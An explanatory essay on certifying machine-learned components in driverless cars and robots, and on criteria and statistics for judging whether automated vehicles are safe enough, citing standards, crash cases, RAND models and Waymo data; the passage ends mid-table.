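# Showing that AI-driven vehicles and robots are safe enough for everyday use, and why their behaviour is hard to explain

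## Why learned components do not fit ordinary safety certification

Safety certification is the procedure by which an authority, an independent assessor or sometimes a manufacturer establishes, before a machine goes into use, that its risk to people is acceptably low. Aircraft, railway signalling and medical devices all go through versions of it. Many of these machines are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical processes. Examples include autopilots, insulin pumps and factory robots. Engineers developed the procedure for software that people write as explicit rules. Newer machines often also contain learned components, which are parts of the software whose behaviour developers fitted to data by training, and several steps of the procedure cannot be applied to these parts.

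A driverless car approaches a pedestrian on a dry city street at dusk. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. The domain covers the places, speeds, weather and traffic they designed the system for, and in this example it includes the conditions on this street.

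A camera delivers each image as a grid of numbers. A neural network (a function with millions or billions of numbers, called weights, set by training) turns the grid into a list of objects. Each entry has a position, a label such as "pedestrian" and usually a probability. Other software combines the list with readings from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to build a model of the surroundings. A prediction component estimates where a detected pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, a planner computes a path and speed that keep clear of the pedestrian, and a controller turns that plan into brake pressure.

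Everything after the network depends on that list. If the network omits the pedestrian because of poor light, the planner may compute a path through the spot where she is standing, and that path is correct given the planner's input.

### What an assessor expects to find

The brake controller at the end of the chain is ordinary software, and certifying it is laborious but well understood. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report by a US expert committee, sets out the usual steps. Engineers look for hazards, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and devise safeguards. They write safety requirements, build the system to meet them, and check the result by testing and analysis. Then they document the process and keep monitoring the system in service.

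One hazard for the brake controller is that the planner requests full braking and the brakes respond late. The matching requirement sets a maximum delay. A programmer writes a routine to meet it, a tester writes tests that measure the delay, and somebody records the links between requirement, routine and tests, which is called requirement tracing. *ReqToCode* (2026), which describes a tool for requirement tracing, treats it as a shared objective of ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 62304 for medical software and DO-178C for aircraft software. An assessor can start from any requirement and find the code that implements it, or start from a piece of code and find the requirement behind it.

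*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) has a table listing the percentage of completion for each compliance objective. One objective is that high-level requirements are traceable to system requirements. Traceability links also have to be maintained. *TVR* (2025), on requirements in the car industry, describes how an old link can remain and point to the wrong thing when someone deletes or merges a requirement.

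Tracing is clerical work in support of an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide the verification of a conventional system into three tasks:

- **Intent:** showing that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- **Correctness:** showing the same of the implementation with respect to the specification.
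- **Innocuity:** showing that anything in the implementation that comes from no requirement, such as the unused functions of a software library, has no unacceptable effect.

For each task, someone must give reasons that someone else can check, and tests supplement those reasons. Tests alone are not enough because aviation's target failure rates are so low that demonstrating them would require an impossibly long period of failure-free testing. Prior confidence in the design reduces the testing needed to a feasible amount.

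### What is missing when a component is trained

Hazard analysis still works for the pedestrian detector. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner carried one out for a camera perception module along the lines of ISO 26262. The hazards they list are easy to state, such as failing to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions or responding too late for the car to brake.

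The first difficulty is specifying precisely what a learned component must do. People understand the requirement "Detect every pedestrian within 60 metres", but a programmer would need a rule for which grids of pixel values contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write that rule. Developers therefore collect images, have people draw boxes around the pedestrians, and train the network to reproduce the boxes. In the words of the National Academies report, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples".

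Training data is always an incomplete specification, since nobody can collect every combination of sensor readings. Safety therefore rests on the assumption that an input lying between two training examples will get a response lying between theirs. The data can also contain mistakes that look like valid examples. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothing, the network learns to reproduce the omission. Coverage is hard to measure, too. The National Academies committee points out that every image is far from every other in raw pixel values. It is unclear what it would mean for a hundred thousand images of dusk to cover the conditions found at dusk.

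Tracing requirements to code also fails. An assessor who asked for the code that detects pedestrians would receive generic routines for multiplying and adding arrays of numbers, and those routines would look much the same if the network detected tumours. What the network detects depends on its weights, and no individual weight can be traced to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a preprint on what aviation certification can teach AI governance, identifies this as the point where neural networks stop fitting DO-178C. It quotes CoDANN II, an earlier aviation report on neural networks, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

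Once its weights are fixed, an ordinary perception network gives the same output for the same input, apart from small numerical effects. The preprint's claim that trained networks also fail this assumption is therefore too strong. An assessor can rerun a test and get the same result, but cannot find out from the weights why the network produced it, and so cannot tell which untested images would give the same result.

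The check for innocuity has the same problem. The National Academies report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, which nobody had asked it to detect. A pedestrian detector might similarly come to rely on zebra crossings, and reading its weights would not reveal this.

The remaining task is to show that failures are rare enough, and training makes this harder. It adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over the data, and an easy way to lower the average is to perform well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. If the data contain many more pedestrians at noon than at dusk, the miss rate at dusk can be far higher than the overall miss rate.

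Researchers have known about the misfit for years. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) assessed the software process requirements of ISO 26262 for use with machine learning and proposed an adaptation. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the standard's 2018 edition does not explicitly mention deep neural networks.

### Harm with nothing broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a programming error. But a car can also hurt someone while every part works as built, if its design cannot handle the situation. This is called a functional insufficiency. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses such dangers under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

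In March 2018, in a case similar to the dusk example, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. In the sequence Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. From 5.2 seconds, the lidar-based classification alternated between "other" and "vehicle", then changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "unknown" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established a trajectory for her.

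That sequence could happen without any part being broken. The National Academies report locates the weakness in the learned vision system, which failed to identify her correctly, while Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on a poor method for merging the sensors' results. They add that developers now have better methods, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

A developer can respond to an insufficiency by narrowing the operational design domain, for example by excluding dusk if the detector is weak in that light. The car then has to recognise when dusk has fallen, and the National Academies committee notes that the system that detects the edge of the domain may itself rely on learned vision and make errors.

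### Three ways to build the car

How much an assessor can inspect depends on how the developers divided up the driving task. The chain from camera to brakes described above is a modular design, with perception, prediction and planning as separate parts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits this design with a "relatively interpretable failure surface". In the case of the missed pedestrian, an assessor can check the log and see that she is not on the list of objects. They can also test the detector by itself on labelled images taken at dusk and report its miss rate.

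When driving software is divided into separate parts for detection and planning, detection scores are only weakly related to the quality of the plan, and the planner works from a summary that omits much of what the sensors recorded. A good detection score is therefore limited evidence that the car drives safely.

In an end-to-end design, developers train the whole mapping from sensor data to driving towards one final objective. The earliest systems turned a camera image into a steering command, and an assessor could do little more than compare inputs with outputs. Current systems often keep some internal structure. UniAD, an influential research system, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organised around the final plan. An assessor can display an intermediate result and check whether a pedestrian appears in it. This is weaker evidence than it would be in a modular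 car, because training determined what the planning part uses from the earlier stages, and a pedestrian who appears in the display may have no effect on the plan.

A vision-language-action model is one neural network that takes camera images and text and outputs movements, often with written reasoning. It might output a braking command together with a sentence stating that a pedestrian is about to cross. For the first time, this gives an assessor something that reads like a reason in plain English, but the sentence may not reflect what produced the braking. Guan and colleagues list grounding language in action as one of the field's open problems and note that earlier surveys paid too little attention to whether language improves the driving or only the explanation.

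### Safe, shown to be safe, explainable, trusted

A readable sentence from a machine can lead people to confuse several different things, such as whether a car is safe and whether anyone can show that it is. The National Academies committee, adapting an international guide, defines a car as safe when the risk it poses is below the level that society tolerates. Whether a car meets that definition depends on the car and the streets it drives on, regardless of what anyone knows about it. Showing that it is safe takes evidence and an argument, so a car could be very safe on its first day of service before anyone could show it.

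Explainability concerns whether people can find out why a component gave a particular output, and it doesn't guarantee that the output is correct or safe. The National Academies committee says of factory robots that understandable behaviour is not necessarily safe. The same is true of cars, since a car can fail to brake even if engineers can later learn why from a clear and accurate log.

Trust is people's attitude towards the machine, and regulators pursue it as a goal of its own. A UN forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, partly to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, notes that people may perceive a system as unsafe even when it meets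 technical definitions of safety.

The workshop report then suggests that a model which gives correct predictions for the wrong reasons should itself count as unsafe. This seems to confuse being safe with being shown to be safe. A detector that recognises pedestrians by the zebra crossings they use might never cause an injury in a town where people cross nowhere else. But its record there would be poor evidence of how it would perform in another town, so an explanation that exposed the shortcut would be valuable. Pavlitska and colleagues similarly judge that a lack of explainability is not directly hazardous, but harms traceability and therefore validation.

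### Guarding the component or assuring it

If nobody can follow the reasoning inside the detector, engineers can build the car so that its safety does not depend on the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. Engineers place little or no trust in the learned component and surround it with simpler parts that they can certify conventionally and that intervene when something goes wrong. Under the alternative, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance in the learned component itself through how they train, analyse, test and restrict it. Real designs fall along a spectrum, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the learned component.

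A guard is enough to keep a drone within a block of airspace. Conventional navigation locates the drone and conventional guidance turns it back, whatever the learned controller outputs. The pedestrian at dusk is a harder case, because a guard that checks the planned path against the car's model of its surroundings will accept a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the model. A guard with its own simple sensing, like the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, does not depend on that model. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such a guard covers only some hazards and that braking hard is a crude remedy.

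Some assurance of the learned perception seems hard to avoid. Groups working on it list hazards and requirements for the component, then specify training data with enough size, coverage and quality to address them. In effect, they trace hazards to data, whereas a conventional engineer would trace them to code. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this as good practice but judge that it does not yet give an adequate basis for trusting the car's model of the world. They say they write from the dependability side, and they invite others to argue the opposite position. Their objection is still hard to answer, because no amount of well-chosen data gives a reason why the detector must be right about the next image.

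### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies committee's leading finding is that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, which the two fields must reconcile if machine learning is to deliver its promised gains in performance and safety. Machine learning researchers mostly try to raise the average score of a single component, and they value methods that work across many environments. Safety engineers start with a whole system in a bounded environment and worry about rare events. The committee found little interaction between the two groups. It also observed that machine learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks, and that some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

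In the National Academies summary of the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, the best image classifier cited labelled 97.0 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, whereas a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. The two figures are only loosely comparable. The classifier's figure counts errors per photograph, while aviation's one in a billion is a rate of catastrophic failure per hour of flight, and a car that misses a pedestrian in one image gets another image a fraction of a second later. But the gap is large enough to support the committee's conclusion that existing machine learning methods will not close it alone, and that engineers have to design the rest of the system around a component that makes mistakes.

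The National Academies committee proposes keeping the outline of the conventional process, with data taking the place of code. Engineers divide the operational design domain into a catalogue of scenarios. For each scenario and each learned component, they state how much training data they need and how the data must vary, and a separate team collects its own data for verification. A pedestrian crossing at dusk would then have its own accuracy target and test set, so poor results at dusk could not be obscured by good results at noon. The scheme does not restore all of the conventional process. The committee accepts that it is valid only if the training data vary in every important way in which the world will later differ from them, and that nobody can check this before the car is on the road.

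## What "safe enough" means

Engineers generally take safety to mean freedom from intolerable risk, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). The review distinguishes absolute safety, which allows no risk, from relative safety, which allows a sufficiently low risk. Only a parked car is absolutely safe, and rules based on the absolute notion leave developers unsure what the law requires and, at worst, keep the technology off the road. Engineers therefore use the relative notion, but they disagree about how low the risk must be and what to compare it with.

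### A fixed failure rate

Aviation sets a numerical safety target. European rules require the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition in a large aeroplane to stay below about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, according to a summary by the training firm Sassofia (2024). A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Engineers do not expect a failure this rare to happen in the combined working life of all the aircraft of one type.

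The aviation figure is hard to apply to cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put US road deaths at about one per 74 million miles. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in 2.5 million hours, or 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Driverless cars that prevented 99 per cent of those deaths would still have a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, so a regulator who applied the aviation figure would have to reject them. The comparison is rough, because aviation's limit applies to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems, whereas a car can fail to detect a pedestrian even when none of its systems is broken.

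*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) mentions a looser target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, from EU rules on automated driving. Burton and McDermid doubt that any single rate is enough. An hour of driving can be on an empty motorway or on a street outside a school, so a rate measured in one mix of conditions is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### Comparing 97 per cent with one in a billion

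The National Academies report compares 97.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, but gives no unit for the error rate. The accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper and appears to be the classifier's score when it gets five guesses per photograph. Naming the object in a photograph is also a different task from finding a pedestrian in a street scene. Suppose, though, that a car's detector misses a pedestrian in 3 per cent of images. Converting that to a rate per hour takes four more numbers, and the values below are invented to show the calculation.

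**Repeated images.** If the camera takes ten images a second and the pedestrian is in view for three seconds, the detector has 30 chances to see her. With a 3 per cent chance of missing her in each image, the probability of missing her in all 30 would be 0.03³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, if the errors were independent. If an error in one image meant an error in every image, the probability would be 3 per cent. The real probability lies somewhere between the two, because her dark coat makes her hard to detect in every image. An assessor needs to know how often the detector misses someone for so long that the car can no longer stop in time. Suppose this happens in 1 encounter in 10,000.

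Radar and lidar may find her when the camera does not. Heavy rain can degrade all three, so the important figure is how often radar and lidar fail when the camera does, assumed here to be 1 in 100.

**Exposure and severity.** Suppose that the car must react to someone in its path once every ten hours, and that one collision in ten is fatal.

Deaths per hour = 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸

If the detector's errors were completely dependent, the second factor would be 0.03 and the result 3 × 10⁻⁶, about seven times the US death rate above. If they were independent, the result would be far below aviation's limit. The same 97 per cent is compatible with either result, so subtracting one figure from the other does not measure how much the rest of the car has to make up for. The National Academies report suggests one remedy, which is to have the component estimate its own uncertainty for each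 input. This would help if the estimate rose in the encounters where the detector keeps missing someone.

### Criteria that turn on what is reasonable

Regulators in the UK commonly require risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. A developer must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost is out of proportion to the harm it would prevent:

Adopt the measure if cost ≤ *k* × harm prevented × value of preventing that harm

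The factor *k* is greater than 1 because British practice favours safety when costs and benefits are close. On its own, the rule allows a very dangerous machine if no affordable improvement exists. It is also awkward to apply to a learned component, because nobody can predict how many misses at dusk another hundred thousand training images would prevent.

According to Koopman and Widen, the prevailing safety criterion in the US and the EU is absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the phrase to a chain of definitions in ISO 26262. ISO 21448 uses it too, but Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on quantifying it. US regulators weigh factors including how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm is, what alternative designs exist and whether removing the risk is feasible. In practice they examine one feature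 at a time and pursue a recall when they find a specific defect.

A car can be less safe than others without being defective. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a fleet in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. There might be no defect to justify a recall, but the roads would become more dangerous if these cars made up most of the traffic.

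### Comparisons with human drivers

A German government ethics commission proposed in 2017 that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. This is called a positive risk balance:

Harm per mile, driverless cars < harm per mile, human drivers in comparable conditions

Whether a driverless car seems safer than human drivers depends on which roads are compared. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest. Suppose human drivers cause 1 death per unit of distance on the safest roads and 3 on average. A driverless car that uses only the safest roads and causes 2 has a lower death rate than the human average, but twice the rate of human drivers on the same roads.

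The vehicle also affects the comparison. If a driverless car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars do not, the braking may account for the whole improvement, and may even hide the fact that the same car would be safer with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Per-mile rates also leave out any increase in travel. If a car causes 10 per cent fewer deaths per mile but is so convenient that people travel 15 per cent further, total deaths rise by 3.5 per cent.

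The average for human drivers includes drunk and speeding ones. A stricter standard asks, for each crash, whether a competent and careful driver would have avoided it. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a newsletter review, calls this the dominant standard in the governance of automated vehicles and objects that human driving killed more than 40,000 Americans in 2023. The objection is partly misplaced, since many of those deaths were caused by careless and drunk drivers, who fall short of this standard.

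The standard has other weaknesses. It would excuse a driverless car that hit a pedestrian on an unlit road, even if its lidar had detected him, because a careful human driver could not have seen him. It is also hard to apply when one software fault or power cut stops hundreds of cars at once and they block fire engines, because no individual driver could cause that.

### One fleet under five criteria

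Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 100 people a year over 100 million miles, 80 of them in vehicles and 20 on foot. A driverless fleet covering the same distance injures 50, 20 in vehicles and 30 on foot. Many of the pedestrians are wearing dark clothing at dusk.

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour | Fails | At 25 miles an hour, the fleet causes about 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ serious injuries per hour. Human drivers cause twice as many. |
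| As low as reasonably practicable | Depends on the available repairs | The fleet fails while an affordable measure is missing. |
| Positive risk balance | Passes | 50 is less than 100. |
| Competent and careful driver | Fails for some crashes | Investigators must ask of each crash whether a careful driver would have stopped in time. |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Probably fails | Misses at dusk form a recognisable pattern that engineers could work on. |

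A fleet can go from failing ALARP to passing it without pedestrians being much safer. Suppose a thermal camera costs $500 per car and would prevent 6 of the fleet's 30 pedestrian injuries each year. Fitting it to 2,000 cars would cost $1 million and prevent 30 injuries over five years, at about $33,000 per injury, so the developer would have to fit it. If no other measure was affordable, the fleet would then pass, even though it would still injure 24 pedestrians a year, compared with 20 under human drivers.

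Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report, which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. Deploying this fleet would go against that recommendation. But if the fleet is kept off the road, 50 people a year will suffer serious injuries it would have prevented.

### The argument for early deployment

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, modelled US road deaths under three policies for admitting driverless cars. One policy admits the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and the other two wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths under any condition they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

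In one scenario in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, reach 80 per cent of miles after 30 years, and save 580,000 lives.

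A simplified version of the calculation shows where the difference comes from:

Lives saved per year = deaths without the cars × their share of miles × reduction in risk per mile

About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. At that rate, self-driving cars that cover 5 per cent of miles and are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save 185 lives a year, rising to about 26,600 if they cover 80 per cent of miles and are 90 per cent safer. Nearly all the benefit comes late, so early deployment matters mainly because it brings that benefit sooner. This rests on the assumptions that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, and that people take decades to replace their cars no matter when sales begin.

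Kalra and Groves found that waiting might lead to few or no extra deaths if cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment. They considered this implausible, but it now looks less so. According to Changing Lanes, the robotaxi company Waymo reports 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human benchmarks in the same cities, over more than 220 million driverless miles. That is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. If the company's figures are right, a small fleet can achieve most of the improvement that took 15 years of public sales in the scenario. The assumption about adoption still holds, because if the cars go on sale later, they will also replace human-driven cars later.

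The argument also assumes that the car is already 10 per cent safer, which somebody has to establish. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, warned policymakers in 2024 not to assume that fully automated vehicles will reduce deaths, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*.

### Who bears the risk

Koopman and Widen object that a total does not show who gains and who loses. If immature self-driving cars raise the risk at first, people on the road today bear that risk so that people in the future can benefit. Many of those exposed are pedestrians who never chose to ride in a self-driving car.

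Koopman imagines an extreme case in which annual US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a driverless car that was speeding and had run a red light. He thinks the public would reject this outcome and would have good reason to, because the deaths fall on a vulnerable group and result from behaviour that nobody would excuse in a human driver.

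Koopman and Widen also argue that an average benefit does not excuse avoidable harm. Courts judge each case on its facts, so a person who has saved a thousand lives is not excused for a negligent killing. Koopman and Widen would hold driverless cars to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible. Their argument is a good reason to compensate victims and fix avoidable faults. It is a weaker reason to keep a fleet off the road. A hospital that saves many patients is also liable for its negligence, but people do not usually conclude that it should never have opened.

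Koopman proposes treating the criteria as separate thresholds and requiring a car to meet all of them. The car should be at least as safe overall as comparable human-driven vehicles, not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall, and obey the rules of the road except where a reasonable driver would not. Once a car meets every threshold, he sees no reason to wait for perfection.

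Koopman's threshold for the average is lower than the 10 per cent improvement in *The Enemy of Good*. The disagreement is about whether a good average is enough, and Koopman accepts that his extra conditions might save somewhat fewer lives at first. Kalra also looks beyond the average. She told RAND that the right standard probably lies between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry.

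### Ten times safer, and nowhere worse

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, a US group founded by people who had lost relatives in crashes or seen them seriously injured, proposed a numerical rule. Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* calls it the Gain & Guard Rule. Before full commercial deployment, a fleet would have to meet two conditions:

- **Gain:** its rates of deaths, injuries and crashes are at most a tenth of the human rates, averaged over all its authorised operational design domains and weighted by exposure.
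- **Guard:** none of these rates is higher than the human rate in any single domain.

The second condition stops a developer from using a good average to hide poor safety in one domain. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles both by day and at dusk. A fleet drives 95 per cent of its miles by day, where it has 0.3 crashes per million miles, and 5 per cent at dusk, where it has 12. Its average of about 0.9 satisfies Gain, but its crash rate at dusk violates Guard.

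The fleet that halved injuries in the city would fail Gain. Whether it met Guard would depend on how regulators defined the domains. Even a separate domain for dusk might not reveal the rise in pedestrian injuries, because total injuries at dusk would still fall if injuries to people in vehicles fell by more than pedestrian injuries rose. Guard compares driving conditions, so it does not directly protect groups of people. According to Changing Lanes, the framework separately requires developers to show that their cars detect people equally well across skin tones, ages, body types and mobility devices.

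Changing Lanes, whose writer contributed to the framework, argues that the tenfold bar is realistic because Waymo already clears it. The review's figures support this for serious-injury crashes, where the 94 per cent reduction is about seventeenfold, but not for all injury-causing crashes, where the 82 per cent reduction is less than sixfold. Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, writes in Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that the bar should eventually rise to a hundred times safer. That matches a survey cited by Koopman and Widen, in which people would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but wanted a hundredfold improvement before the risk was broadly acceptable.

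The framework addresses Kalra and Groves's argument with a five-stage certification process, from simulation to full deployment. Supervised pilots could begin at lower thresholds, for example two and then four times safer than human drivers. Developers could then learn on real roads, which addresses the assumption about learning. The process does less about adoption, because most of the lives saved in the RAND scenarios depend on driverless cars replacing ordinary ones in large numbers, which the rule would delay.

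Guard is also hard to check. Americans drive roughly a hundred million miles for each road death, so a fleet in a small domain drives too few miles for a regulator to tell from deaths whether it is dangerous or just unlucky. Changing Lanes suggests judging each domain by more frequent events, such as injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, and agreeing beforehand how much driving a domain needs before its record counts.

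## What a record of operation can prove

The most direct way to find out whether a driverless fleet meets a safety target is to let it drive and count the failures. The rarer the failure, the more miles this takes.

### From clean miles to a claim

Suppose a car has the same small probability *r* of causing a death in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is:

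(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

A dangerous car can have a clean record by luck. To limit the chance of this to 5 per cent, an assessor sets e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *rn* = 3.0, so:

*n* ≈ 3 / *r*

After this many clean miles, an assessor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r*. This means that a car with a rate of *r* or higher would produce such a record at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the car is 95 per cent likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before anyone tested it.

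Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the formula to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3.0 in the formula becomes 4.7. More frequent events require much less driving. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one are enough.

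### Showing an improvement

A clean record of 275 million miles supports the claim that a car is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is slightly better takes far longer, because the assessor has to tell two similar rates apart. If the human rate is *h* and the car's true rate is *a*, the expected difference over *n* miles is (*h* − *a*)*n* deaths. Chance makes the car's own count vary by about √(*an*). For 95 per cent confidence, the difference must be at least 1.645 times that variation, which gives:

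*n* = *a* × (1.645 / (*h* − *a*))²

For a car that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the test needs about 5 billion miles. It would still miss the improvement half the time, because the number of deaths is as likely to be above its expected value as below it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. An improvement of 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles. The early-deployment policy in *The Enemy of Good* admits cars once they are 10 per cent safer, but nobody could establish from deaths that a car had reached that level.

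Large improvements are much easier to detect. A car with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a 92 per cent chance of causing no more than one death over 435 million miles, which would be few enough to show that it was safer than human drivers.

### Aviation's target and the limits of testing

Proving from operating records that aircraft meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need about 340 years.

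Two papers from 1993 showed that software engineers cannot easily avoid this problem. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examines redundancy as a solution. Three separately written programs that each fail once in a thousand hours would all fail together once in a billion hours if their failures were independent. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a task, and confirming independence to the required precision would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. The same objection applies when a car's designers multiply the failure rates of its camera and lidar to estimate how often both will fail together.

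Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for *t* hours without failing will run for another *s* hours is:

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another thousand without one. Anyone who wants to be confident that it will run without failure for much longer must have had good reason to trust it before the test began. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) applies this argument to driverless cars.

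### Adding what engineers already know

Bayesian inference can take those earlier reasons into account. An assessor states how probable each failure rate is before testing, then updates the probabilities as the miles accumulate. But nobody can honestly give a probability for every possible rate, and when failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the details the assessor made up.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference for this problem. The assessor has to supply only a few judgements. The main one is a probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious engineering goal, which is a failure rate of at most ε. The method then considers every set of beliefs consistent with those judgements and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car. If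 the assessor wants to show that the rate is below *p*, the worst case puts all the remaining probability just above *p*, where an unacceptable car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. With no failures, the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence is approximately:

*n* = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate as *p* and a rate a hundred times lower as ε.

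| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles needed to show that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

The 10 and 90 per cent results are theirs, and the other two follow from the formula. The method relies on how confident the assessor is before the driving starts. In the bottom row, an assessor who is already 95 per cent sure that the car is superbly safe needs no road testing at all. Prior evidence can cut the driving by three quarters, but only if someone can justify a starting confidence of 90 per cent.

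Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on conventionally verified guards, such as a simple subsystem that brings the car to a stop. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars. The method also requires far more driving after a failure. In one of their examples, a single death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. The requirement is higher because an assessor who expected almost no deaths has to take one as strong evidence that the car misses its safety goal.

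These calculations all treat each mile as a separate trial. If a fleet drives the same streets every day, a million miles without a failure may be closer to a thousand such miles repeated a thousand times. A very long record without failures can be a sign that the tests resemble each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under a conservative analysis, doubt about whether the tests are independent eventually undermines the confidence gained from failure-free running.

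### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo has the best-documented record of driving without a human driver. Its safety data page lists 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's own researchers designed the method for comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers, and published it in peer-reviewed journals. Their last peer-reviewed comparison covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo used the same method on newer data for its latest figures.

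Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It counts crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, on roads other than motorways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most.

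The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges are standard 95 per cent intervals based on those counts, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
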